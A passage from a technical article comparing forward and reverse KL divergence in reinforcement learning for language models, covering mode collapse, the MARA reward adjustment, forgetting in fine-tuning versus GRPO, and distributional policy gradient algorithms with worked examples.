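KL(π‖p) compares the model with the target and is zero at the optimum. KL(π‖a), the penalty that keeps the model close to the base model, is still positive at the optimum (0.33 in the example with β = 0.5). Some developers replace this penalty with the forward KL, KL(a‖π). For the model that never answers A and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions, KL(π‖p) is 0.127, KL(π‖a) is 0.693 and KL(a‖π) is infinite. GDC minimizes a fourth divergence, the forward KL from the target, KL(p‖π).

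The usual description of reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering concerns how a model errs when it cannot match its target. It says nothing about which target a penalty creates. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the target for the forward-KL penalty. Apart from a constant, the objective is

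Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ a(y) log π(y)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must leave this sum unchanged. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) + β a(y)/π(y), must therefore have the same value Λ for every output that the base model can produce. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = β a(y) / (Λ − r(y))

When the base model can produce an output with the highest reward, Λ is larger than that reward, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 determines Λ. For the four answers at β = 0.5, Λ is 1.309 and the optimum is A 0.19, B 0.49, C 0.24 and D 0.08. This optimum differs from the tilted target, and the difference grows as β falls. The table gives the probability that each optimum assigns to the wrong answer.

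| β | Penalty KL(π‖a) | Penalty KL(a‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

With the usual penalty, errors shrink exponentially in 1/β. With the forward-KL penalty, they shrink only in proportion to β.

The forward-KL penalty also does little to keep the model from writing texts that the base model would almost never write. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a reward of 2 to a nonsense text with a base probability of 10⁻²⁰. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, the tilted target would make that text only about 13 times as probable as before, which is still practically zero. But the optimum under the forward-KL penalty puts 62.5% of its probability on the nonsense text. KL(a‖π) weights outputs by their base probability, so it penalizes the model for neglecting common texts but hardly at all for adding rare ones.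 Training would reach the forward-KL optimum only if the model happened to sample the nonsense text.

Training with this penalty also does not minimize a forward KL divergence to a fixed target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, unless the reward is the same for every output, the target would have to include the term r(y)π(y), which changes with the model.

Some developers use the forward-KL penalty without meaning to. GRPO implementations commonly estimate KL(π‖a) with a formula called k3, which for each sampled token is a/π + log(π/a) − 1, where a and π are the token's probabilities under the two distributions. The average of k3 over samples from the model equals KL(π‖a). But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that the gradient of k3, (1 − a/π)∇log π, averages to the gradient of KL(a‖π) for the next token. A training run described as using a reverse-KL penalty may therefore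 have used something close to a forward one.

### How many good answers the target keeps

Under the tilted target, Z cancels from the ratio of any two probabilities:

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = (a(y₁)/a(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if every output with a high reward also has a high probability, and they use this ratio to argue that common settings prevent the target from being multimodal. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a commonly used value, the target makes the better one about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A trivial difference in reward is therefore enough to leave effectively one answer. If these were the only two outputs, the forward-KL penalty would still make the better one 200 times as likely.

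When two outputs have equal rewards, as two correct answers do under a verifier, the exponential factor is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference model at every β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. This ratio can be very large for long texts. If the log-probabilities of two correct 200-token proofs differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, one proof is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as the other.

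When two outputs differ in both reward and base probability, β determines which is more likely under the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The two outputs are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The higher-reward output is more likely below that value and less likely above it. Their probabilities are within a factor of three of each other only for β between about 0.08 and 0.31, and at β = 0.01 the higher-reward output is about ten billion times as likely.

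According to the published abstract, weak penalties and equal rewards tend to produce targets concentrated on one high-reward region, whether the penalty is forward or reverse KL and whatever the training algorithm. The abstract lists the type of penalty, its strength, the reward and the base model as the four things that define the target. The first preprint, from 2025, had treated the type of penalty as less important.

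For graded rewards and a small β, the arithmetic supports this conclusion. For equal rewards it needs a qualification, because one mode can include many texts, such as different wordings of the same proof strategy. The target gives each strategy the same share it has among the base model's correct outputs. If the base model divides its correct proofs evenly between two strategies, so does the target. An equal-reward target therefore has one mode only if the base model's correct answers were already concentrated in that mode.

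*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every action a positive probability whenever the base model does. That is true, but a positive probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and an output that unlikely will never be sampled in practice.

Other papers attribute mode collapse to something other than the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that minimizing reverse KL reinforces the first good answer that training finds, and *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of divergence a neglected key to preserving diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximizing the average reward and describes the KL term as only counteracting the collapse.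 It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. If each update holds that divisor fixed, the average update is Σ r(o)∇log π(o), which is the gradient descent direction for the forward KL divergence from a target proportional to the reward.

These explanations are compatible. A model can lose diversity because its target has only one mode, or because training fails to match a target with several modes.

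### Paying more for rare good answers

If the target is at fault, a developer can change it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA, which adjusts the rewards so that all good outputs become equally likely under the target. It has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which an output counts as good.
2. Among the good outputs in the current batch, take the one that the base model finds most likely as the anchor z.
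3. Replace the reward of every good output y with r(z) + β(log a(z) − log a(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

The bonus for an unlikely output exactly offsets its lower base probability. If r̄ is the new reward, a(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) therefore equals a(z) exp(r(z)/β) for every good y. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C gets 1.35 and D gets 1.90. The target probabilities become 0.07 for A and 0.31 for each correct answer. This derivation applies to the usual penalty. Under the forward-KL penalty, the same bonus raises D's probability too far in this example, to 0.58.

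A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts clumsy and rambling solutions along with clear ones, and there are far more clumsy and rambling ones. The new target makes all accepted texts equally likely, whereas the base model gives fluent texts higher probability. A model that matched the target exactly would therefore write poorly. In practice, the problem is limited because training reaches only texts that the model samples.

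In the simplest of the preprint's three experiments, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2 in a given format, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up producing only one number. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often, with no loss of reward. The target alone doesn't explain the collapse of the ordinary runs, since equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, implying that some settled on 2. A target that favours 1 can't explain those runs, so the training process must have contributed.

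In the second experiment, Qwen3-1.7B answered open-ended chat questions, and a reward model scored the answers. A different reward model scored the answers to the test questions. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
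| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the test rewards and 0.25 for the counts of distinct answers, so only the forward-KL version differs clearly from the others. Semantic diversity, which uses embeddings to compare the meanings of answers, fell in every trained model, and MARA did not restore it.

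The third experiment used a language model that generates molecules as text, with rewards for binding strength and ease of synthesis. In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-reward molecules than the standard algorithm, REINVENT, with the same number of evaluations. Measures of broad structural variety hardly changed. This is unsurprising because MARA makes high-reward outputs equally likely regardless of how different they are.

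### Two comparisons of penalty direction

Two experiments on the direction of the KL penalty reach opposite results. Such experiments can look like evidence for or against forward KL as an alignment objective.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO suppresses rare words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning. To protect these words, the researchers build a proxy distribution by taking the current model's next-token distribution, discarding tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability, and rescaling the rest. They then penalize the divergence from this proxy to the model, but only at very unlikely tokens that were kept in the proxy and belong to answers with below-average rewards. With Qwen3-14B, the full method averaged 60.2% on five mathematics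 benchmarks, against 57.4% for GRPO under the same sampling scheme. Forward KL, KL(proxy‖π), clearly beat reverse KL, which they attribute to forward KL penalizing the model only when it nearly eliminates plausible tokens.

The proxy assigns zero probability to the discarded tokens and the model does not, so KL(π‖proxy) is infinite. The reverse version must therefore have relied on some approximation, which makes the comparison less even than it looks.

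*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* favours the reverse penalty toward the base model and suggests that the forward penalty keeps outputs more random than mathematics requires. With k3 estimators on Qwen3-1.7B, the reverse penalty led on five of six benchmarks when the model had sixteen attempts. It scored 84.8% against 75.6% on MATH500 but trailed by 11.8% to 18.9% on the 2025 AIME. When the estimator was changed slightly by subtracting a baseline, the forward penalty led on MATH500 by 75.2% to 68.3%.

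The forward estimates are also doubtful. The paper's appendix analyses them for samples from the base model, but the training samples came from the model being trained. On samples from the model being trained, the simplest forward estimator, log(a/π), averages to −KL(π‖a). Unless the implementation reweighted the samples, subtracting this estimate as a penalty would have rewarded the model for moving away from the base model.

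Even without these problems, neither experiment would test forward KL to a target. Huang and colleagues measure KL between the model and a trimmed copy of itself, and the other experiment measures it between the model and the base model. Neither the trimmed copy nor the base model is defined using the reward, which still enters training through GRPO. A proper test would fix one explicit target p and compare training on KL(p‖π) with training on KL(π‖p).

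*MaD-RL* (2026) makes that comparison using uniform and peaked targets. In one setting, forward KL gave the closest match on held-out prompts in all sixteen combinations of reward form, target and measure of fit. On the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, all the objectives matched the uniform target closely, but reverse KL came closest to the peaked one. The experiments do not isolate the cause of this difference.

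## Why forward KL resists collapse, and where the argument fails

The usual argument that forward KL preserves diversity has three steps:

1. KL(p‖π) is infinite if the model π gives zero probability to any output that the target p contains.
2. The target keeps the variety of the base model.
3. A model with a low KL(p‖π) therefore keeps that variety too.

Kruszewski and colleagues make this argument for the filtered target. They attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to reverse KL, which lacks forward KL's infinite penalty. Each step of the argument is correct under some reading but weaker than it sounds.

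### How strong the penalty is

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also calls forward KL, which is mass-covering, "zero-avoiding" or "inclusive", and reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, "exclusive". A mode here is a region of high probability, such as one way of proving a theorem.

Language models compute token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. As Go and colleagues note, such a model gives every text a positive probability, so the infinite penalty for zero probability never applies. Forward KL still penalizes the model for making an output too rare, but this penalty grows only with the logarithm of p/π. Suppose 1% of the target's answers use an unusual proof strategy, and the model uses it 100 times less often but otherwise matches the target. Then KL(p‖π) is 0.036 and KL(π‖p) is 0.009. If the model uses the strategy once in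 ten billion answers, the forward divergence is still only 0.17, or less than 0.001 per token for a 200-token proof.

Reverse KL also penalizes missing modes, though less than forward KL does. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, argues that under reverse KL a model can collapse to a single mode without penalty, because an output with zero probability contributes nothing to the sum. But the lost probability has to go to other outputs, which raises their contributions. A model that keeps only a share s of the target, in the original proportions, has a reverse KL of −log s, so dropping 1% of the target gives a penalty of about 0.01. Unlike the forward penalty, the reverse penalty has an upper limit.

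The second step gives little protection when the base model's correct answers are already nearly all alike, since filtering keeps their proportions.

Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* uses, provides a bound for the third step. It implies that no group of outputs can fall short of its target probability by more than √(KL(p‖π)/2). At a divergence of 0.02, a strategy with a 30% share in the target must keep at least 20%. A 200-token text with an average divergence of 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 2, at which the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The inequality also holds for reverse KL, although *TMPO* presents the guarantee as one that reverse KL cannot offer.

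*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves a similar bound for diversity. It measures how often two samples repeat or resemble each other, and shows that the difference between the model's rate and the target's is at most proportional to the square root of KL(p‖π). In its experiments, fine-tuned models were sometimes less diverse than their targets and sometimes more, depending on the model and dataset. More training data from the target brought them closer to their targets in every case.

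These bounds apply to models that already have a low forward KL, and training on forward KL doesn't guarantee a low value. When Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include a given word in its texts, training on forward KL ended with a higher KL(p‖π) than training on the other objectives they tried.

### Two tokens that must match

The two directions give clearly different results when the model cannot represent the target. Take texts of two binary tokens, with a target that gives probability 0.5 to 00 and 0.5 to 11. The model picks the two tokens independently, so it cannot make the second match the first. If u and v are its probabilities of writing 1 in the first and second position, then

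KL(p‖π) = log 0.5 − ½ log[(1 − u)(1 − v)] − ½ log(uv)

Forward KL is smallest at u = v = 0.5, where all four sequences have probability 0.25. Half of the model's outputs are then 01 or 10, which the target excludes. Under reverse KL, any probability on 01 or 10 makes the divergence infinite, so the model must always write 00 or always write 11.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Divergence minimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
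| Target | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Best model, forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | log 2 |
| Best model, reverse KL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | log 2 |

Both divergences equal log 2, about 0.69, so they don't show which model fits better. The forward model has twice as many different outputs as the target, and the reverse model has half as many. A developer who needs every output to be valid would choose the reverse model, while one who can check outputs afterwards would choose the forward model.

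Reverse KL does not always pick one mode, however. Suppose the base model writes the four sequences equally often, a verifier rewards 00 and 11, and the target is the tilted one from KL-penalized reinforcement learning. When β is above 0.5, the best independent model under reverse KL is also the uniform model. Below 0.5, reverse KL favors one matching sequence. At β = 0.4, that sequence has a probability of 0.73 and the other matching sequence 0.02, and at β = 0.1 the favored sequence has a probability of 0.9999. Forward KL gives the uniform model at every β, because each token on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under the target.

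*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes how forward KL leads a model to "fill in the gaps" between its training texts, and attributes the model's ability to write new sentences to this. In the two-token case, the gaps are the forbidden sequences. A model that could make its second token depend on its first would cover both permitted sequences and produce nothing else, so covering the target does not by itself require filling the gaps.

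### Capacity or the course of training

Real language models can do this, since they condition each token on the earlier ones. If a model can represent the target, forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the model matches it. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *DRIFT* to justify replacing reinforcement learning with weighted fine-tuning. They add that near the target the two divergences differ by at most a constant times the cube of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a target of 0.5 and 0.5 and a model of 0.55 and 0.45, both divergences are about 0.005. This bound has little bearing on collapse, because a model that has lost a mode is not near the target. The constant also depends on the smallest probabilities in the target, which are tiny for long texts.

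Any lasting difference between the two directions must therefore come from limited capacity, from the path that training takes, or from finite samples. It is not obvious that capacity is unlimited even for a large model. To match the filtered target exactly, the model must choose its next token t after a beginning h with probability

p(t|h) = a(t|h) × V(h, t)/V(h)

where V is the chance that the base model, continuing from that point, ends with a correct answer. Suppose a base model starts a proof in two ways equally often, and one leads to success 2% of the time and the other 0.2%. The target starts the first way 91% of the time. To reproduce this, the network has to judge from an opening line how likely the proof is to succeed. Larger networks should judge better, but for hard problems none will be exact.

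Training can also cause collapse without any limit on capacity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a model with one adjustable softmax score per outcome, which can represent every distribution that gives each outcome some probability. Under exact gradient ascent on the average reward, the ratio between outcomes i and j changes as

d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢAᵢ − πⱼAⱼ

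where A is an outcome's reward minus the average. With equal rewards, the more probable outcome still gains faster. We can follow this equation for the four-answer question, starting from the base model. By the time the error rate has fallen from 50% to 1%, about 88% of the correct answers are B, 10% are C and 2% are D. The filtered target has 60%, 30% and 10%. The gradients here are exact, the model can represent the target, and the reward does not distinguish the three answers, so the loss comes entirely from the path.

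With a KL penalty, the training target includes all three answers, but the pull back towards a neglected answer is weak. In the same kind of model, the gradient of reverse KL with respect to an answer's score has that answer's current probability as a factor. The gradient of forward KL is π(y) − p(y). If two answers should be equally likely and the model gives the second 0.01, the upward push on its score is 0.49 under forward KL and 0.045 under reverse KL. At 0.0001, the pushes are 0.5 and 0.0009. This difference may be the best reason to expect forward KL to resist collapse in large models, because it doesn't depend on limited capacity. But the gradient must be estimated well, which is difficult when the samples come from a model that hardly ever gives the second answer.

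Go and colleagues ran an experiment without the capacity limit. They took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture, so an exact match was possible. With reverse KL, the entropy of the outputs dropped sharply, then recovered, and the model converged to the target. With forward KL, progress was slow by every measure, including forward KL itself, and the total variation distance increased. They attribute this to noisy gradients. Mode-seeking under reverse KL was thus temporary here, but a developer who had stopped training early would have seen a collapsed model.

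They also varied model size on a different task, generating text with positive sentiment. The differences between objectives persisted from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. If limited capacity were their main cause, we would expect them to shrink as the model grew. This is modest evidence against that explanation, since both models are small by current standards and nobody knows how closely the larger one could fit the target.

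Kruszewski and colleagues propose a more direct test. Their objective has a setting α that moves from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1, and they suggest raising it gradually during training. If the final model is more diverse than one trained at a high α throughout, the path taken during training matters. If the two are equally diverse, the best fit available to the network matters more. They leave this test to future work, although they already attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence "within a restricted parametric family". The result could also be hard to interpret. Their runs last 200 updates, and a model that spent only the last few at a high α might stay diverse because it had too little time to change.

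The paper's existing comparison cannot settle the question either. The GRPO runs that lost the most diversity had no KL penalty, and reverse KL is undefined without one, as the paper points out. The dynamics of plain reward maximization explain the loss of diversity in those runs more directly.

### Why fine-tuning forgets more than reinforcement learning

Two 2025 studies of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task, seem to contradict the case for forward KL. They found that supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes forward KL with the example answers as the target, causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. If forward KL protected what a model already does, fine-tuning should cause less forgetting.

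Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared GRPO, using a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. Because settings such as the learning rate affect the trade-off between learning a new task and retaining old abilities, they trained dozens of models and compared each method's best results. GRPO left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them, most after training on mathematics.

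In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The fine-tuning data were correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two largest of the four models.

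| Model | Trained task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of KL. They simulated a target with two bell curves, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it forgot slightly less with forward KL, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve against 0.70 with reverse KL. When the model had two curves, it lost 0.12 with forward KL, while reverse KL moved the small curve to its new place and left the large one nearly intact. But according to the main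 text, the samples for forward KL came only from the new curve. A model that fit those samples perfectly would lose the old curve, so the forgetting under forward KL follows from the choice of data. The model also began to forget with reverse KL when the new curve was farther away.

The same problem affects the comparison of real models. As Lambert explains, fine-tuning in this analysis targets the training data, while reinforcement learning targets the reward-optimal model, so switching methods changes the target as well as the direction of the KL. A larger model's answers may differ from the smaller model's in style, length and reasoning, and training on them with forward KL teaches the smaller model all of these differences. GDC derives its target from the model's own distribution, so anything the constraint does not cover should stay the same.

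Shenfeld and colleagues tested such a target on a toy problem. They trained a small network to label images of handwritten digits, counting any label with the same parity as the digit as correct, and measured forgetting on images of clothing. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary set of correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the base model in KL caused less. Those closest labels follow the filtered target, so in this test forward KL to the filtered target gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one.

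They also found that KL(a‖π), measured on the new task, predicts forgetting well whatever the training method. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem and 71% in language models. They attribute the success of reinforcement learning to its tendency to find the correct model closest to the base model. Their supporting theorem concerns an idealized procedure that repeatedly filters the model's outputs and refits the model to those that remain. Plain gradient ascent does not always find the closest model. In the four-answer calculation above, it ends at a KL divergence of 0.83 from the base model, while the closest model with the same error rate is at 0.64.

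Defenders of forward KL will find a result from Chen and colleagues the hardest to explain. They sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. This procedure minimizes forward KL to the filtered target, estimated from a small sample, yet it caused severe forgetting. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on outside data and 0.3 when trained with GRPO.

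A poor fit to the target can explain part of this. For that Llama model, KL(a‖π) on the MMLU prompts was 39.3 after fine-tuning on its own answers and 4.1 after GRPO. Correcting the answers doesn't require such a large change, since a model that went from 40% to 99% correct and otherwise kept its old proportions would have a divergence of only about 2.1. But distance from the base model isn't the whole explanation. The smaller Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0, and the correlation between divergence and forgetting across all runs was only 0.52.

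Chen and colleagues reduced forgetting by generating new answers from the current model at the start of each pass. Fine-tuning on these answers matched or exceeded the accuracy of fine-tuning on outside data, with little or no forgetting. In theory, refreshing the data leaves the training target unchanged, because filtering an already filtered distribution changes nothing, so the improvement must come from the samples and the path of training. Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on the chemistry task. Training only on the current model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, whereas a method that learned from another model's wrong answers caused about as much as fine-tuning. Both results suggest that the source of the data explains the difference, since fine-tuning on correct answers is a forward-KL update wherever the answers come from.

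Forgetting is also a different problem from mode collapse. These studies measure accuracy on prompts outside the training set, while the mass-covering argument concerns the range of answers to one prompt. A filtered target for mathematics questions doesn't specify how the model should respond to a request for a poem, so a model could match the target perfectly and still write worse poems. A model could also keep all its old skills but give only one proof of each theorem.

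### Forbidden outputs that remain

Forward KL is more tolerant of bad outputs than of missing good ones. For a filtered target, it splits exactly into two parts. If a share s of the model's outputs pass the test, and π₊ is the model's distribution among those that pass, then

KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖π₊) + log(1/s)

The first term measures how well the model reproduces the variety of permitted outputs, and the second measures how often it breaks the constraint. The second term is 0.01 when 1% of outputs break the constraint and 0.105 when 10% do. Making the 1% proof strategy 100 times rarer adds as much to the divergence as letting 3.6% of outputs break the constraint. Developers may accept that tradeoff for theorem proving, where a proof checker catches the failures, but few would accept it for a ban on dangerous instructions.

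When the target allows some failures, forward KL can still miss it by a wide margin. In one of Go and colleagues' experiments with required words, the forward-KL models included the word in 45% of outputs on average, against 60% to 66% for the other objectives. This experiment apparently used the tilted target, which would include the word about 65% of the time if β was 0.1, as in their sentiment experiment. In that case, the models trained with the other objectives came close to the target, and the forward-KL models fell about 20 points short. Noisy training probably accounts for much of that gap, since a model that can represent the target minimizes forward KL by matching it.

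Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence to a constraint could be more concerning in alignment than in mathematics, and mention methods that still use a verifier when the model answers. A verifier repairs forward KL's typical failure more easily than reverse KL's. In the two-token example, discarding 01 and 10 from the forward model's outputs gives exactly the target distribution, though it takes two samples on average to get one accepted output. The same check doesn't change the reverse model's outputs, because that model produces only one of the two permitted sequences.

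## Distributional policy gradient algorithms

If developers could sample from the target p, they could minimize forward KL with ordinary supervised training, drawing texts from p and making them more probable under the model. But the energy-based model P can only score texts, not generate them. The distributional policy gradient (DPG) therefore draws texts from a distribution that is easy to sample and weights each one to correct for the difference between that distribution and p.

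### From cross-entropy to weighted samples

Lowering KL(p‖π) is the same as lowering the cross-entropy CE(p, π). Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The direction that lowers the cross-entropy fastest is

−∇CE(p, π) = Σ p(y) ∇log π(y)

This is an average over samples from p. Multiplying and dividing each term by the probability q(y) under another distribution turns it into an average over samples from q:

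−∇CE(p, π) = Σ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y)) × ∇log π(y)

The distribution q is called the proposal, and it must give some probability to every output that p contains. Since p(y) = P(y)/Z, a program can use the weight P(y)/q(y) instead of p(y)/q(y). The two differ by the factor Z, which is the same for every output and only changes the size of the steps. The algorithm samples y from q and moves the parameters by

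learning rate × (P(y)/q(y)) × ∇log π(y)

Parshakova and colleagues stress that the method needs only a score P and a proposal. For a filtered target, computing P(y) = a(y) b(y) means running the base model on the text to get a(y) and applying the test to get b(y).

For a filtered target, if the proposal is the base model, the weight is b(y), which is 1 for texts that pass the filter and 0 for texts that fail. If the proposal is the model in training, the weight is a(y) b(y)/π(y), which is large for passing texts that the model now gives much lower probability than the base model does.

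Every token in a text gets the same weight, whether or not it helped the text pass the test. Parshakova and colleagues suggested using actor-critic methods from reinforcement learning to estimate how much each token contributed.

### Replacing the proposal

A proposal that rarely produces what the target wants wastes most of its samples. Khalifa and colleagues therefore let the proposal improve along with the model, in an algorithm they call KL-adaptive DPG:

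1. Set the model π and the proposal q to the base model a.
2. Sample a batch of outputs from q.
3. For each output, compute P(y)/q(y) and update π with the formula above. The proposal stays as it is.
4. Use the same outputs to estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q).
5. If π is closer to the target than q is, replace q with a copy of π. Go back to step 2.

At the start, the proposal q equals the base model a, so training on a filtered target means imitating the base model's samples that pass the filter. The weights become less trivial once q differs from a.

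Khalifa and colleagues estimate Z for the comparison in step 4, but the outcome does not depend on it. The difference between the two divergences is

KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖π) = (1/Z) × (average of (P(y)/q(y)) log(π(y)/q(y)) over samples from q)

and Z only affects its size, not its sign. What can go wrong is the average itself, since a proposal that has never produced some part of the target cannot show whether π covers that part.

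To test the replacement rule, Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include one required word in every text. The words were "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which appear in roughly one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts. They compared the rule with a version that uses total variation distance in step 4 and with a fixed proposal, using three random seeds and 10,000 updates per run. Both adaptive versions converged much faster than the fixed proposal, and the gap grew as the word became rarer. This is expected, because with "Vampire" and a fixed proposal, about 9,999 samples in 10,000 have a weight of zero. The choice between KL and total variation made little difference.

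A lower forward KL from the target does not guarantee a better proposal. In the four-answer question, the filtered target gives B 0.6, C 0.3 and D 0.1. A model that has drifted to A 0.10, B 0.80, C 0.08 and D 0.02 has a forward KL of 0.385 from this target, against 0.693 for the base model. The rule would therefore adopt it, even though it produces C and D only about half as often as the base model does. The average squared weight, a common measure of how noisy the estimates will be, is also slightly higher, at 2.08 against 2.00 for the base model. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no obviously best measure for judging a proposal.

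The same procedure can add constraints to a model that already meets some. Khalifa and colleagues suggest starting from the model trained on the old constraints, which should be closer to the new target than the base model is. They expect this to save time but did not test it.

### Why the update does not maximize a reward

When the proposal is the model itself, the DPG update has the same form as the policy gradient used in reinforcement learning. For a fixed reward R(y), the gradient of the average reward is the average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over the model's samples. DPG replaces R(y) with P(y)/π(y). Unlike a fixed reward, this ratio changes whenever the model does, so DPG does not maximize its average.

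Korbak and colleagues write out the full gradient for a reward that depends on the model:

∇(average of R(y)) = (average of ∇R(y)) + (average of R(y) ∇log π(y))

An ordinary policy gradient omits the first term on the right because a fixed reward has zero gradient. With a KL penalty, the term is present but averages to zero, as shown earlier. With R(y) = P(y)/π(y), the term no longer averages to zero. The gradient of R(y) is −(P(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y), so the first term is the negative of the second, and the full gradient is zero.

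The average of P(y)/π(y) over the model's samples is Σ π(y) × P(y)/π(y) = Σ P(y) = Z for any model that gives every output in the target some probability. Since the average is the same for all such models, training cannot increase it. DPG keeps only the second term, which on its own is the gradient that lowers forward KL, multiplied by Z. Korbak and colleagues call P(y)/π(y) a pseudo-reward for this reason.

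A program has to treat the pseudo-reward as a constant when it computes the update, because differentiating through it would cancel the learning signal. Developers also can't judge progress by a rising average reward, as they usually would in reinforcement learning, so they have to track a divergence or the share of outputs that meet the constraint.

Within a single update, though, each sample's pseudo-reward is a fixed number, so techniques for reducing noise in policy gradients still work. Korbak and colleagues, for example, subtract a baseline of Z, the average pseudo-reward. Dividing the result by Z gives p(y)/π(y) − 1.

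### One update on the four answers

The drifted model from above is right 90% of the time, but it has lost much of its variety and gives B in eight of nine correct answers. The table compares the effects of DPG and a plain verifier reward on this model. In the last two rows, the model has one adjustable score per answer, and each score moves by its exact average update with a learning rate of 1.

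| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered target p | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drifted model π | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| DPG: p/π − 1 | −1 | −0.25 | +2.75 | +4 |
| Verifier: reward minus average | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Model after one DPG step | 0.104 | 0.756 | 0.115 | 0.025 |
| Model after one verifier step | 0.086 | 0.819 | 0.076 | 0.019 |

DPG penalizes the correct answer B because the model assigns it more probability than the target does. C and D have large positive pseudo-rewards and gain probability. When the model is trained on the verifier's reward instead, all three correct answers earn the same reward, so B gains fastest because the model samples it most often. C and D then lose probability, even though every sample of them earns a positive reward.

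A KL penalty helps only partly. With β = 0.1, the weights become −0.68, +0.06, +0.22 and +0.25, so C and D get larger weights than B. Their probabilities still fall slightly in this step because B is sampled much more often.

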